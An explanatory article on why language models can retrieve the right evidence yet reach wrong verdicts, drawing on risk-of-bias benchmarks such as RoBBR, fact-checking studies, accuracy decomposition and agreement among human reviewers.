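# Why language models can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion

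## Finding evidence and judging from it

People ask language models many questions that a document can answer, such as whether a clinical trial was sound, whether a claim in the news is true, or what a contract allows. The model has to find the relevant passages and then draw the right conclusion from them. Some models do one of these well and the other poorly, and a single accuracy score does not measure the two separately.

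In an example from *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read two sentences from a clinical trial report and rated how well the trial had hidden upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients. According to one sentence, the trial assigned patients using computerized random numbers and opaque envelopes. Under the rating criteria, envelopes had to be opaque, sealed and sequentially numbered to qualify as "low risk", and a report that left those details open had to be rated "unclear risk". In its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the opaque envelopes and noted that the sentences didn't mention seals or numbers. It still answered "low" because the description leaned towards a method that usually suffices, so its error came in the step from the evidence to the rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic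 model from the same year, noted the same gap in the same sentences and answered "unclear", as the criteria require.

Evidence retrieval means finding the passages relevant to a question. Evidence synthesis means interpreting, combining and weighing those passages to reach a conclusion. The verdict is the final answer the task asks for, such as a label, a chosen option or a stated conclusion. Researchers usually check retrieval against gold evidence, the passages that human experts or annotators marked as the basis for the correct verdict.

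The verdict has its own name here because it can differ from the conclusion a model has just reached. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), an automated fact-checker assessed the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that this refutes the claim, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. A program that checks verdicts found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

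### Two senses of retrieval

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that "retrieval" can mean either searching a collection for documents or locating a passage in text the model has already been given.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents from a collection and a language model answers from them. The search component ranks the collection's passages against the query. Sparse search ranks them by shared words, taking into account how often each term occurs and how long the document is. Dense search turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's, so it can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the query. Hybrid search merges both rankings. The system then pastes only the top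 few passages into the model's prompt. In their larger test, Pavlíček and colleagues searched about twenty million Wikipedia passages, took at most 40 candidates from each search and gave the model no more than eight.

Long-context reading has no search component. The user supplies the whole text, and the model processes it as tokens (words or pieces of words), weighing earlier tokens as it produces each new one. Models of the Llama 3 and Claude 3 generation could already take in more than 100,000 tokens. Retrieval here means picking out the right words from the input. Du and colleagues measure it by asking the model to recite the relevant text and counting any deviation from the original as a failure.

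In practice a system often has to find evidence and judge from it together, since a model that receives eight passages must still locate the useful sentence among them. There are also stages in between, such as choosing which pages to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), a study of models that search and open web pages on their own, describes a run in which the search results listed three of the four pages known to hold the evidence. The model opened none of them and named the wrong mosque. In another run the model opened a section containing the answer, "Red", but replied "white". The study counts the unopened pages as a failure of selection and the wrong colour as a failure of synthesis. Anyone who reports how often a model "found" the evidence has to specify whether that means listed, opened or read.

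### Splitting accuracy into its parts

Once that is settled, overall accuracy breaks down exactly:

P(correct) = P(found) · P(correct | found) + P(missed) · P(correct | missed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and P(missed) is 1 − P(found). To estimate the terms, a tester must record whether the model found the evidence for each question and whether it answered correctly. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of how models use records of past conversations, similarly checks whether a simple search reaches the gold conversation and whether the system's original answer was right.

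P(found) is the success rate of retrieval, and it depends on the collection as much as on the system. When Pavlíček and colleagues shrank the collection to little more than the gold evidence, one hybrid search retrieved that evidence in full for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

P(correct | found) is the success rate of synthesis, but it overstates a model's judgement if the model tends to find the evidence on easier questions. An oracle-evidence test avoids this problem by giving the model the gold evidence on every question.

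P(correct | missed) is often far from zero. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the supplied text did not contain enough information to answer them. They describe several ways this happens. A guess is right half the time on a question with two possible answers. Sometimes the model has parametric knowledge of the answer, meaning that it can answer from its training alone. Sometimes the text supplies part of the information needed and training supplies the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress had played in a sitcom. The text listed actresses without their roles, so the model had to know the role from training.

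Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, also measured how often a model is right without the evidence. They deleted the gold evidence from documents in five datasets, then asked for a verdict. GPT-4 was still right 53–72% of the time. Its 53% score was on deciding whether a comment is a personal attack, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 72% on deciding whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, where guessing would give 33%. Elbakian and Carton suspect that documents often contain other usable evidence that the annotators did not mark. If so, in some of the cases a tester records as "missed", the model still had evidence to judge from.

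*FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a test of evidence-based diagnosis for financial AI systems, shows how often a system can be right without complete evidence. Excluding nine technical failures, the test had 428 cases. The system had sufficient evidence in 79 of them and was right in 64 (81%). It lacked complete evidence in the other 349 and was right in 254 (73%). Retrieving the full evidence therefore contributed little to the overall accuracy of 74%, since four out of five correct labels came without it.

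*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) drops the term and approximates accuracy as the chance that the evidence is sufficient times the chance of a correct answer when it is. This is reasonable for questions about a user's own past conversations, which a model can hardly answer from training. For the financial cases, however, the approximation would give an accuracy of 15%, while the true figure is 74%.

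This example uses two invented models, A and B, and made-up numbers to show why the breakdown is useful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the evidence | 80% | 50% |
| Right when it finds the evidence | 50% | 70% |
| Right when it misses the evidence | 30% | 22% |
| **Right overall** | **46%** | **46%** |
| Overall, if it always found the evidence | 50% | 70% |
| Overall, if it never misjudged evidence it found | 86% | 61% |

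The sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46 for A and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.46 for B, so the two would tie on a leaderboard. A needs better judgement, because it does little better with the evidence (50%) than without it (30%), and a perfect search engine would raise its score by only four points. The same engine would raise B's score by 24 points, so B needs better search.

Improving B's evidence finding by ten percentage points would raise its overall accuracy by 4.8 points, and the same improvement in judging would raise it by 5. Because these gains are so close, the case for working on one or the other depends on how much room B has left to improve in each. For A, the same ten points would add 2 points overall in finding and 8 in judging. A third option is to let A search and B judge. If B read A's passages as well as it reads its own, the pair would be right about 60% of the time.

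### Why the split is a simplification

Deciding what is relevant already takes some understanding, although the formula treats finding and judging as separate steps. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Alder does not appear in the claim, so a searcher has to combine the first two passages and see that Alder's location is still missing before knowing to look for the third.

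Finding sentences within a single paper requires similar skills. Wang and colleagues asked models to find the sentences behind expert reviewers' ratings of medical studies. Two embedding models, which rank sentences by similarity of meaning, found less than a quarter of the points the reviewers had relied on, while GPT-4o found nearly half.

Even deciding whether the evidence has been found can require inference. Joren and colleagues count a text as sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes the text sufficient. A keyword search for "France" would miss both sentences.

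Errors in judging can also spoil the search, because a model that misreads an early passage then searches for the wrong thing. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tries to limit the effect of such errors. One run of the model gathers passages, and a fresh call to the same model answers from only the question and those passages, without the reasoning that led to them. A misreading during the search then no longer carries over directly into the answer, but it can still affect which passages the fresh call receives, and the fresh call can't recover a passage that the first run never found. The split is therefore best used to locate where an error surfaced, though its cause may be earlier.

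### Systematic reviews and how reviewers rate evidence

Much of the test material for both abilities comes from medicine, where reviewers have long done both jobs by written rules and recorded their reasons. Cochrane, a not-for-profit network of researchers, health workers and patients that produces systematic reviews, defines such a review as an attempt to collate all the evidence that fits criteria fixed in advance, in order to answer a specific question. Fixing the criteria in advance guards against reviewers picking the studies they like. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) note in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that the World Health Organization has used dozens of Cochrane reviews for its guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria. They add that a full review often takes more than two years after its plan is published, which helps explain the interest in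 automating parts of the work.

A risk-of-bias rating is the reviewers' estimate of how likely a study's methods are to have distorted its result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the current Cochrane tool, RoB 2, which covers five areas: randomization, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting of results. In each area, reviewers answer a set of mostly factual questions, and an algorithm turns their answers into a proposed rating of "low", "some concerns" or "high". The reviewers then accept or overrule the proposed rating and write down why. The overall rating must be at least as severe as the worst rating in any area. In the older version of the tool, the middle rating is "unclear".

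GPT-4o's mistake about the envelopes concerned allocation concealment, which is part of randomization. Concealment means that nobody knows the next assignment until the patient has joined. If staff can see that the next patient will get a treatment they distrust, they can delay a patient they favour until the other treatment comes up. Higgins and colleagues warn that some human reviewers confuse concealment with blinding, which hides the treatment after assignment. The other sentence that GPT-4o received said that the trial withheld "allocation information" to reduce bias, which could refer to either concealment or blinding. GPT-4o took it as further support for concealment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the ambiguity. The newer tool lets reviewers infer good practice from context, such as a large trial run by an experienced unit, but the two sentences contained no such context.

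Risk of bias concerns a single study's result. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, rates the whole body of evidence on one outcome. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, define certainty as the extent to which one can be confident that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies generally starts at low. Reviewers then move it down, usually by one level for each serious problem, for any of five reasons:

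- risk of bias in the studies
- results that disagree without explanation
- evidence that answers a slightly different question
- imprecise estimates
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

One review can contain evidence at several levels of certainty. In Schünemann and colleagues' example, on compression stockings for long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots is high-certainty. The evidence that they reduce swelling is low-certainty, because the people measuring it used an unvalidated scale and knew who had worn stockings. A model that rates flawed trials too generously would tend to overrate the certainty of the whole body of evidence.

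### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the items a model returned that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the model returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

That last property matters for risk-of-bias ratings because the labels are unevenly distributed. Of the 906 ratings that Wang and colleagues took from Cochrane reviews for testing, 562 are "low". A program that always answered "low" would have an accuracy of 62% but a macro-F1 of about 26%.

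## A benchmark on which two models led in opposite tasks

GPT-4o's mistake about the envelopes comes from RoBBR (Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports), a benchmark that Wang and colleagues first posted in November 2024 and revised in 2025. It covers more than 500 medical papers that expert reviewers had already assessed for systematic reviews. The main comparison is between models from mid-2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do. They are still useful for comparing how well models find evidence with how well they judge it, because RoBBR tests the two separately, and two models with nearly the same final score scored very differently on the two tasks.

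### Three tasks from one set of reviews

Reviewers who use the older Cochrane tool write a short justification beside each rating. For example, they may justify a rating of "high" for missing data by noting how many patients dropped out and from which group. Wang and colleagues turned these ratings and justifications into three tasks.

The first task is support sentence retrieval. The model receives a paper and a type of bias, and has to return the sentences that the reviewer's justification is based on. Because justifications tend to paraphrase the paper and make several points at once, Wang and colleagues split each one into aspects, or single pieces of information, and used GPT-4 to link each aspect to the sentences that express it. People validated the procedure.

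An invented trial of a skin cream shows how the scoring works. Suppose the reviewer wrote that 12 of 80 patients dropped out, that most of them were in the cream group, and that the analysis left them out. That makes three aspects. A sentence in the paper's results says that twelve of the 80 patients missed the final visit, nine of them in the cream group, which covers the first two. A sentence in the methods says that the analysis included everyone who attended the final visit, which covers the third. The discussion mentions the loss of 12 patients again. Two sentences are enough to cover all three aspects, so only two count towards the score:

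Aspect Recall Ratio @ Optimal = (aspects covered by the model's k sentences) / (all aspects in the justification)

Here k is the smallest number of sentences that covers every aspect. A model scores 3/3 if it returns the results and methods sentences, but 2/3 if it returns the results and discussion sentences, because the discussion sentence covers no additional aspect.

In the second task, support judgment selection, the model reads the whole paper and picks the reviewer's actual justification from seven options. GPT-4 wrote three of the six wrong options. A model that guessed at random would be right 14% of the time.

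In the third task, the model reads the paper and rates it "low", "unclear" or "high" for a given type of bias. Macro-F1 measures how well its ratings match the reviewers'.

### Opposite leads and equal totals

GPT-4o led in retrieval and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in selection. On the ratings the two were 0.2 points apart, at 42.1 and 41.9.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
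| Finding the supporting sentences | 47.5 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| Choosing the reviewer's justification | 47.2 | 59.9 | 53.2 |
| Rating the risk of bias | about 42 | about 42 | 38.8 |

The selection task had 465 test items. If a selection score is the percentage of items answered correctly, Sonnet's 12.7-point lead over GPT-4o has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. GPT-4o's 8.3-point lead in retrieval is less certain. With 313 items, its standard error is up to 3.9 points, so the lead is a little over two standard errors. Both estimates treat the two models' results as independent, but the models worked on the same items, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.

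GPT-4o and Sonnet seem to have tied on the ratings because their different strengths offset each other. Multiplying a model's two scores gives a rough estimate of its chance of finding the evidence and then reading it correctly, and the result is 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Sonnet. But Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did worse than both on the ratings, even though its product is 0.24. It was within two points of GPT-4o in retrieval and six points ahead in selection, so it should have at least matched GPT-4o on the ratings if the first two tasks captured everything the third requires. It fell three points short, though with about 900 test ratings that gap could be chance.

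The benchmark's tasks don't test the step from a correct description of the study to the right label, which is where GPT-4o went wrong in the envelopes example. A model can pick the reviewer's justification out of seven options and still give a rating that is too severe or too lenient.

Newer models provide more direct evidence for this. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models answer the questions in RoB 2, the newer Cochrane tool, and used a program to turn the answers into a rating by Cochrane's rules. They also asked the same models for the rating directly. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size and family as Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with the experts 58% of the time when the program produced the rating and 37% when the model did. On departures from the planned treatment, where the rules branch most, the figures were 59% and 15%. Applying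 the rules to the model's own answers therefore gave much better ratings than asking the model directly. The difference was only three points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (71% with the program, 68% without) and practically zero for OpenAI's GPT 5.1. If Llama-3.1-70B had the same weakness as Llama 3.3 70B, that would account for its poor result on RoBBR's final task.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3-8B, by training it further on examples of the tasks. Its retrieval score rose by 18 points and its selection score by three. Reviewers often cite similar kinds of sentences, such as those about random number tables, sealed envelopes or patients lost to follow-up, and a small model can probably learn to spot them without understanding much more about trial design. Some of the gain may also have come from learning how the task was scored, for instance that repeating a point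 wastes a sentence. Fine-tuning a small model is a fairly cheap way for a team to improve retrieval on a narrow task, although it did little for judgement here.

### Swapping the sentences

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of evidence affects the rating by giving the judging model only a set of sentences and varying where those sentences came from. The scores below are for the resulting ratings.

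| Source of the sentences | GPT-4o judges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | not reported |
| Gold evidence | 46.1 | 49.4 |

With GPT-4o as the judge throughout, better evidence sentences raised the score by 14.6 points from the top of the table to the bottom. Changing the judge while keeping the gold evidence raised it by 3.3 points. In this experiment, retrieval made far more difference than the choice between these two judges.

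The second comparison is also statistically weaker. With 300 ratings, about the size of the retrieval test, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points. Macro-F1 is usually less stable than accuracy because a handful of rare labels determine a third of the score. The 3.3-point gap is therefore compatible with no difference between the judges.

Even with gold evidence, both models scored below 50 on a scale where always answering "low" scores about 26. For judges of this quality, perfect retrieval would have solved well under half of the problem. The gap between the judges also shrank, from 12.7 points in selection to 3.3. Sonnet's advantage in recognising the right justification evidently did not carry over fully to choosing a label, which fits Llama's results.

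The two empty cells, both with Sonnet as the judge, would be the most useful to someone choosing models. The scores on the separate tasks suggest using GPT-4o to find the sentences and Sonnet to judge them, but that pair is missing, as is Sonnet judging from its own sentences. Without these results, it's unclear whether GPT-4o's sentences are better for any judge or only for GPT-4o, which may work better with passages it would have picked itself. Testing every finder with every judge would separate the two explanations.

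GPT-4o got the lowest score, 31.5, when it worked from the sentences Sonnet had returned, whereas Sonnet scored about 42 when it rated whole papers. GPT-4o may have been a slightly weaker judge, but that accounted for about three points on gold evidence. If the two tests used comparable items, the rest of the gap probably arose because Sonnet used more of the paper when rating it than it listed under a sentence limit. Its retrieval score would then understate how much evidence it finds in ordinary use.

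### Other explanations for the reversal

The selection task tests retrieval as well as judgement, because the model sees the whole paper and has to locate the relevant passages before it can tell which justification fits them. Sonnet's lead on this task therefore seems more impressive, given its lower retrieval score. It could equally mean that the retrieval score measures something narrower than the finding a model does when it reads to answer a question.

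The sentence limit is one reason to suspect this. A careful reader often wants two passages that confirm each other, such as a statement in the methods and a matching number in the results. Under RoBBR's metric, the second passage adds nothing to the score and takes up space that might have gone to a passage on another aspect. If Sonnet tended to choose confirming sentences and GPT-4o tended to choose sentences on different aspects, GPT-4o would score higher even if both had found the same evidence. Sonnet would still be worse at selecting short extracts for another model to use, and the score of 31.5 suggests that its extracts left out information GPT-4o needed.

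GPT-4's role in building the benchmark is a more serious worry because it could have skewed both tasks toward the observed result. GPT-4 decided which sentences express which aspect, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, may match sentences to aspects in a similar way, which would help it in retrieval. GPT-4 also wrote half of the wrong options in the selection task. A related model might be more likely than an unrelated one to choose options written in that style, which would hurt GPT-4o in selection. Both effects are conjectures, but together they could produce some of the reversal without any difference in ability.

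Llama's scores suggest that GPT-4o's relation to GPT-4 does not explain the whole split between the two tasks. Llama has no such relation, yet it beat Sonnet in retrieval by more than six points and finished just behind GPT-4o, so a model can outdo Sonnet there without a family advantage. The swapping experiment also supports this, because GPT-4o matched human reviewers' ratings of studies better when it worked from its own sentences than from Sonnet's. The concern remains for selection, where both Sonnet and Llama beat GPT-4o, as one would expect if GPT-4's wrong options were especially hard for GPT-4o.

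*ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used an independent data set of 245 trials in children that experts had assessed by hand with RoB 2. It tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the tool's questions. The models answered from five different selections of text: the passage an expert had marked as evidence; the one, three or five paragraphs that a separate embedding model had selected as closest to the question; and the full paper. The scores are micro-F1, which pools all the questions.

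| Text supplied | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Passage marked by an expert | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| One retrieved paragraph | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Five retrieved paragraphs | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Full paper | 0.66 | 0.71 |

In the three rows with retrieved paragraphs, both models read the same text, which neither had chosen, and had to match answers that people had given without any model's help. Sonnet led by five points each time, so GPT-4's wrong options are probably not the only reason for its better judgement in RoBBR. The lead is less than half as large as in RoBBR's selection task, but the two tasks differ too much for the difference in leads to measure GPT-4's influence. The first row covers only the 442 of 4,403 questions for which experts had marked evidence, so its two-point gap could be chance.

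Other results in the same table complicate the finding that better sentences matter most. Both models did better with the full paper than with any selection of paragraphs. With only the top paragraph, Sonnet still scored 0.60, although in a separate check the embedding model's first choice was the expert's passage just 27% of the time. Chintalapati and colleagues think the expert markings are incomplete, and Elbakian and Carton suspected the same of their five datasets. If RoBBR's labels have similar gaps, some sentences it counts as misses were also good evidence.

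### Newer models on some of the same ratings

Huang and colleagues combined 335 RoBBR items with 713 from a similar collection called RoBIn for their 2026 benchmark. They tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike in RoBBR, the models read a shortened extract instead of the whole paper, which makes the evidence easier to find, and they had to quote their evidence and give a rating in the same answer. The main results also pool items from both collections, so they can't be compared with the 2024 scores of around 42. But they show how well models both find and judge evidence on the same item, which RoBBR's separate tasks do not.

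Huang and colleagues judged whether a model had found the evidence by comparing its quotation with the one the human reviewers had given. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the amount of text the two quotations share divided by the amount that appears in either, and counted a similarity of at least 0.8 as strong evidence. The reasoning failure rate is the share of those cases in which the model's rating was wrong, or 1 − P(correct | found) in the terms used earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate at 18.6%, and the medical model Baichuan M2 had the highest at 40.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, successors to the two models that had each led on a different task in 2024, had rates of 25.9% and 26.7%, so little of the 2024 gap between the two companies' models in judging risk of bias is visible here.

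The failure rate hardly changed when the researchers made the threshold stricter or looser. This is good evidence that some wrong ratings do not come from missing the passages the reviewers cited.

The name of their second measure, the "blind guess rate", is harder to accept. The rate is the share of all cases in which the rating was right but the similarity fell below 0.8, and it ranged from 31.6% to 48.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute these answers to what the models remember from training. But if the reviewers quoted two sentences and the model quoted the same two plus a third of equal length, the similarity would be 0.67. A correct rating would then count as a blind guess, although the model had quoted everything the reviewers did. The results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that such cases are common, since its rate fell from 46.5% at a threshold of 0.9 to 3.1% at a threshold of 0.1. Nearly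 all of its supposed guesses therefore came with at least some of the right text.

Huang and colleagues also ran an oracle-evidence test with one model. The model rated 64.2% of items correctly when it had the extract and had to quote from it, and 61.4% when it had only the reviewers' sentences. In RoBBR, gold evidence had produced the best ratings. The two findings are compatible because RoBBR compared gold sentences with sentences that a model had picked, while this test compared them with a longer passage that kept its context. The 2.8-point gap comes from a single run, and Huang and colleagues call it diagnostic rather than causal.

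With only the gold sentences, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 54.3% on studies with the middle rating but fell from 68.3% to 63.1% on "low" studies. A trial may look less well run when the model sees only two sentences of its report, which would make the model less likely to rate it "low". That would improve accuracy on the middle category but reduce it on trials whose good practice would have been clear from the rest of the text.

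### How far human reviewers agree

All of these scores count a model as wrong when it differs from the reviewers who happened to rate the study. Other reviewers often differ from them too. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches two raters would produce by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

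*Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the ratings that the same physical therapy trials had received in different reviews, with up to 74 trials for each item.

| Item in the older Cochrane tool | Same rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 90.4% | 0.82 |
| Random sequence generation | 85.1% | 0.69 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 70.2% | 0.53 |
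| Selective reporting | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 61.6% | 0.37 |
| Other sources of bias | 66.7% | 0.31 |

For blinding of participants and staff, kappa was −0.04, so the reviews agreed no more often than they would by chance. The pattern makes sense. Reviewers nearly always agree on whether a report describes a proper method of concealment, but how many missing patients are too many is a matter of opinion unless somebody has set a limit.

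Other comparisons found less agreement. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane authors' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with those of a blinded panel. Kappa was 0.02 for the overall rating, and the median for the individual items was 0.19. The main source of disagreement was 45 trials that the Cochrane authors rated "high" and the panel rated "unclear". Reviewers who disagree in this way may well have the same facts, since both ratings are common responses to a report that leaves something out.

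*Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* found that 34 of 729 reviews gave different ratings for missing data in different places despite giving the same explanation. One review rated trials with the explanation "No missing data" as "low" in some places and "unclear" in others. Most review teams were at least consistent with themselves, but RoBBR combines ratings from many teams, and a model has no way to determine which team's habits it should follow.

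Raters still disagree when they use the newer tool, RoB 2, despite its detailed questions and fixed rules. Two annotators working with Chintalapati and colleagues answered the RoB 2 questions for the same 20 trials and reached a kappa of 0.40. Both used software that suggested an answer to each question, which might have been expected to increase their agreement. In *Effectiveness of booster strategies to promote physical activity maintenance*, a review of 40 studies, the average kappa between pairs of its raters was 0.35.

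Training and stricter instructions may help. The protocol *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* describes earlier studies in which kappa ranged from 0.13 for selective reporting to 0.74 for sequence generation. The research team had obtained mostly higher values after fixing decision rules in advance and training the raters intensively. They suspected that these two measures explained the improvement and designed the new study to test this.

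When Wang and colleagues introduced RoBBR, they concluded that models fall well short of experts. That comparison is less clear because experts disagree with each other, so an expert would not score 100 on the benchmark either. In the table above, reviewers from different teams gave different ratings in 10–38% of cases, depending on the item. The reasoning failure rates in Huang and colleagues' test were similar, at 19–40%. This does not show that models now match reviewers, because the trials were different and strong evidence may be more common where the rating is straightforward. But it does mean that some of the "failures" are probably ratings that another qualified reviewer would have accepted.

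Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, showed how much a model's result can depend on whose ratings it is compared with. They had ChatGPT-o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, assess 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses with RoB 2. The same model ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 against the researchers' own human panel and 0.14 against the ratings in the original reviews.

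Gold evidence has a similar weakness. Dhrangadhariya et al. (2026) had people mark the passages in trial reports that bear on each risk-of-bias question, and found that this remained difficult for the more subjective questions, even with visual aids. RoBBR's retrieval task uses one reviewer's justification as the complete list of relevant evidence, so a model loses points if it returns a different but defensible set of sentences.

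None of this easily explains why GPT-4o and Sonnet changed places between two tasks. Random inconsistency in the labels affects both models and tends to shrink the gaps between them. But a consistent difference in strictness can favour one model over another on the rating task. ChatGPT-o3 was stricter than the human reviewers in Gandhi and colleagues' study. Chintalapati and colleagues' automated system, running GPT-3.5, rated 101 of another 276 trials as high risk, while the people who checked its answers settled on 47. A model with a strict threshold scores lower against lenient reviewers than against strict ones, even when it has found and understood every relevant sentence.

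## Telling missed evidence from misread evidence

A model that gives a wrong answer after an incomplete search might have given the same answer with all the evidence in front of it. *FinRCA-Bench* counts 95 errors as retrieval failures, because the system lacked complete evidence, and 15 as reasoning failures, because it had enough. That six-to-one ratio may overstate the role of search, since the system was only eight percentage points more accurate with sufficient evidence than without it. If complete evidence had raised accuracy by those eight points in the cases that lacked it, about 29 of the 95 errors would have disappeared, leaving 66.

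A tester has to change the evidence and rerun the model to find out which errors better evidence would fix. An oracle-evidence test gives the model the gold evidence, while a removal test deletes that evidence and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

### Supplying and removing the gold evidence

Elbakian and Carton ran both tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, using 300 items from each of five datasets. In the ordinary condition, the model read a document, quoted the evidence and then gave a verdict. In the other three conditions, it received the document plus the gold evidence, the gold evidence alone, or the document with the gold evidence removed. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

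| Dataset and task | Finds its own evidence | Evidence and document | Evidence alone | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC: is this answer to a question about a short text correct? | 86% | 89% | 83% | 66% |
| SciFact: does an abstract support a scientific claim, contradict it or neither? | 83% | 95% | 91% | 63% |
| WikiAttack: is this comment a personal attack? | 74% | 81% | 92% | 53% |
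| Evidence Inference: did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 89% | 91% | 92% | 72% |
| HealthFC: does a review or trial support a health claim, refute it or neither? | 78% | 95% | 85% | 68% |

Pointing out the evidence helped most on HealthFC, by 16 points, and hardly at all on Evidence Inference. On HealthFC, GPT-4 scored ten points lower with the evidence alone than with the surrounding document as well. On MultiRC, giving the model only the evidence was worse than letting it search for the evidence itself. Huang and colleagues found a similar loss when they cut trial reports down to the reviewers' sentences.

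The left-hand scores for two of the datasets leave out many items. GPT-4 returned no valid quotation for 40% of the Evidence Inference items and 15% of the HealthFC items, and the published counts show that its score in the ordinary condition excludes those items. The two scores behind the two-point gain on Evidence Inference therefore don't cover the same 300 items.

### Four kinds of error

Elbakian and Carton then sorted the errors from the ordinary condition by two criteria: how much of the gold evidence the model had quoted, and whether it got the item right when it received that evidence along with the document. This gives four groups:

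- **Retrieval issue:** the model missed the gold evidence and was right once it had it.
- **Unexplainable:** the model missed the gold evidence and was still wrong once it had it.
- **Confounding evidence:** the model had already quoted the gold evidence, but was right only when the prompt pointed it out. Elbakian and Carton blame the other passages it had quoted alongside.
- **Misinterpretation:** the model had quoted the gold evidence and was wrong both times.

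| GPT-4's errors | Retrieval issue | Unexplainable | Confounding evidence | Misinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (41) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| SciFact (50) | 5 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| WikiAttack (77) | 0 | 5 | 26 | 46 |
| Evidence Inference (19) | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| HealthFC (55) | 40 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Retrieval issues made up 73% of the errors on HealthFC but only 8% (15 of 187) on the other four datasets combined. Gemini's errors followed a similar pattern, with retrieval issues making up 24 of 54 errors on HealthFC and 9 of 48 on SciFact, although they made up 15 of 38 on Evidence Inference. Any overall figure for how often models fail to find evidence would therefore depend heavily on which datasets were included.

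Some of the errors that disappeared when the model received the evidence would probably have disappeared anyway, because Elbakian and Carton ran both models with random variation switched on and drew new worked examples for each item. Pavlíček and colleagues switched that variation off, and running their fact-checker twice on identical inputs still changed 11 of 293 answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The counts for retrieval issues and confounding evidence are therefore likely to be somewhat too high. Rerunning the ordinary condition without any help would show by how much.

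The same experiment also suggests that finding evidence and judging it are related. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's quotations matched the gold evidence with an average F1 of 0.62 when its verdict was right and 0.38 when it was wrong. The averages were 0.71 and 0.59 on MultiRC, 0.76 and 0.11 on SciFact, and 0.85 and 0.15 on WikiAttack. HealthFC was the only dataset where the difference was too small to rule out chance. Missing evidence may have caused some of the wrong verdicts, or some documents may be harder both to search and to interpret.

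### Labels without gold evidence

The two widest gaps, on SciFact and WikiAttack, are also the least trustworthy. WikiAttack's annotators marked evidence only in comments they considered attacks. In SciFact, a claim labeled "no information" has no supporting or contradicting sentences to mark, and in Elbakian and Carton's example the evidence list beside that label is empty. An empty set of gold evidence can therefore reveal the label.

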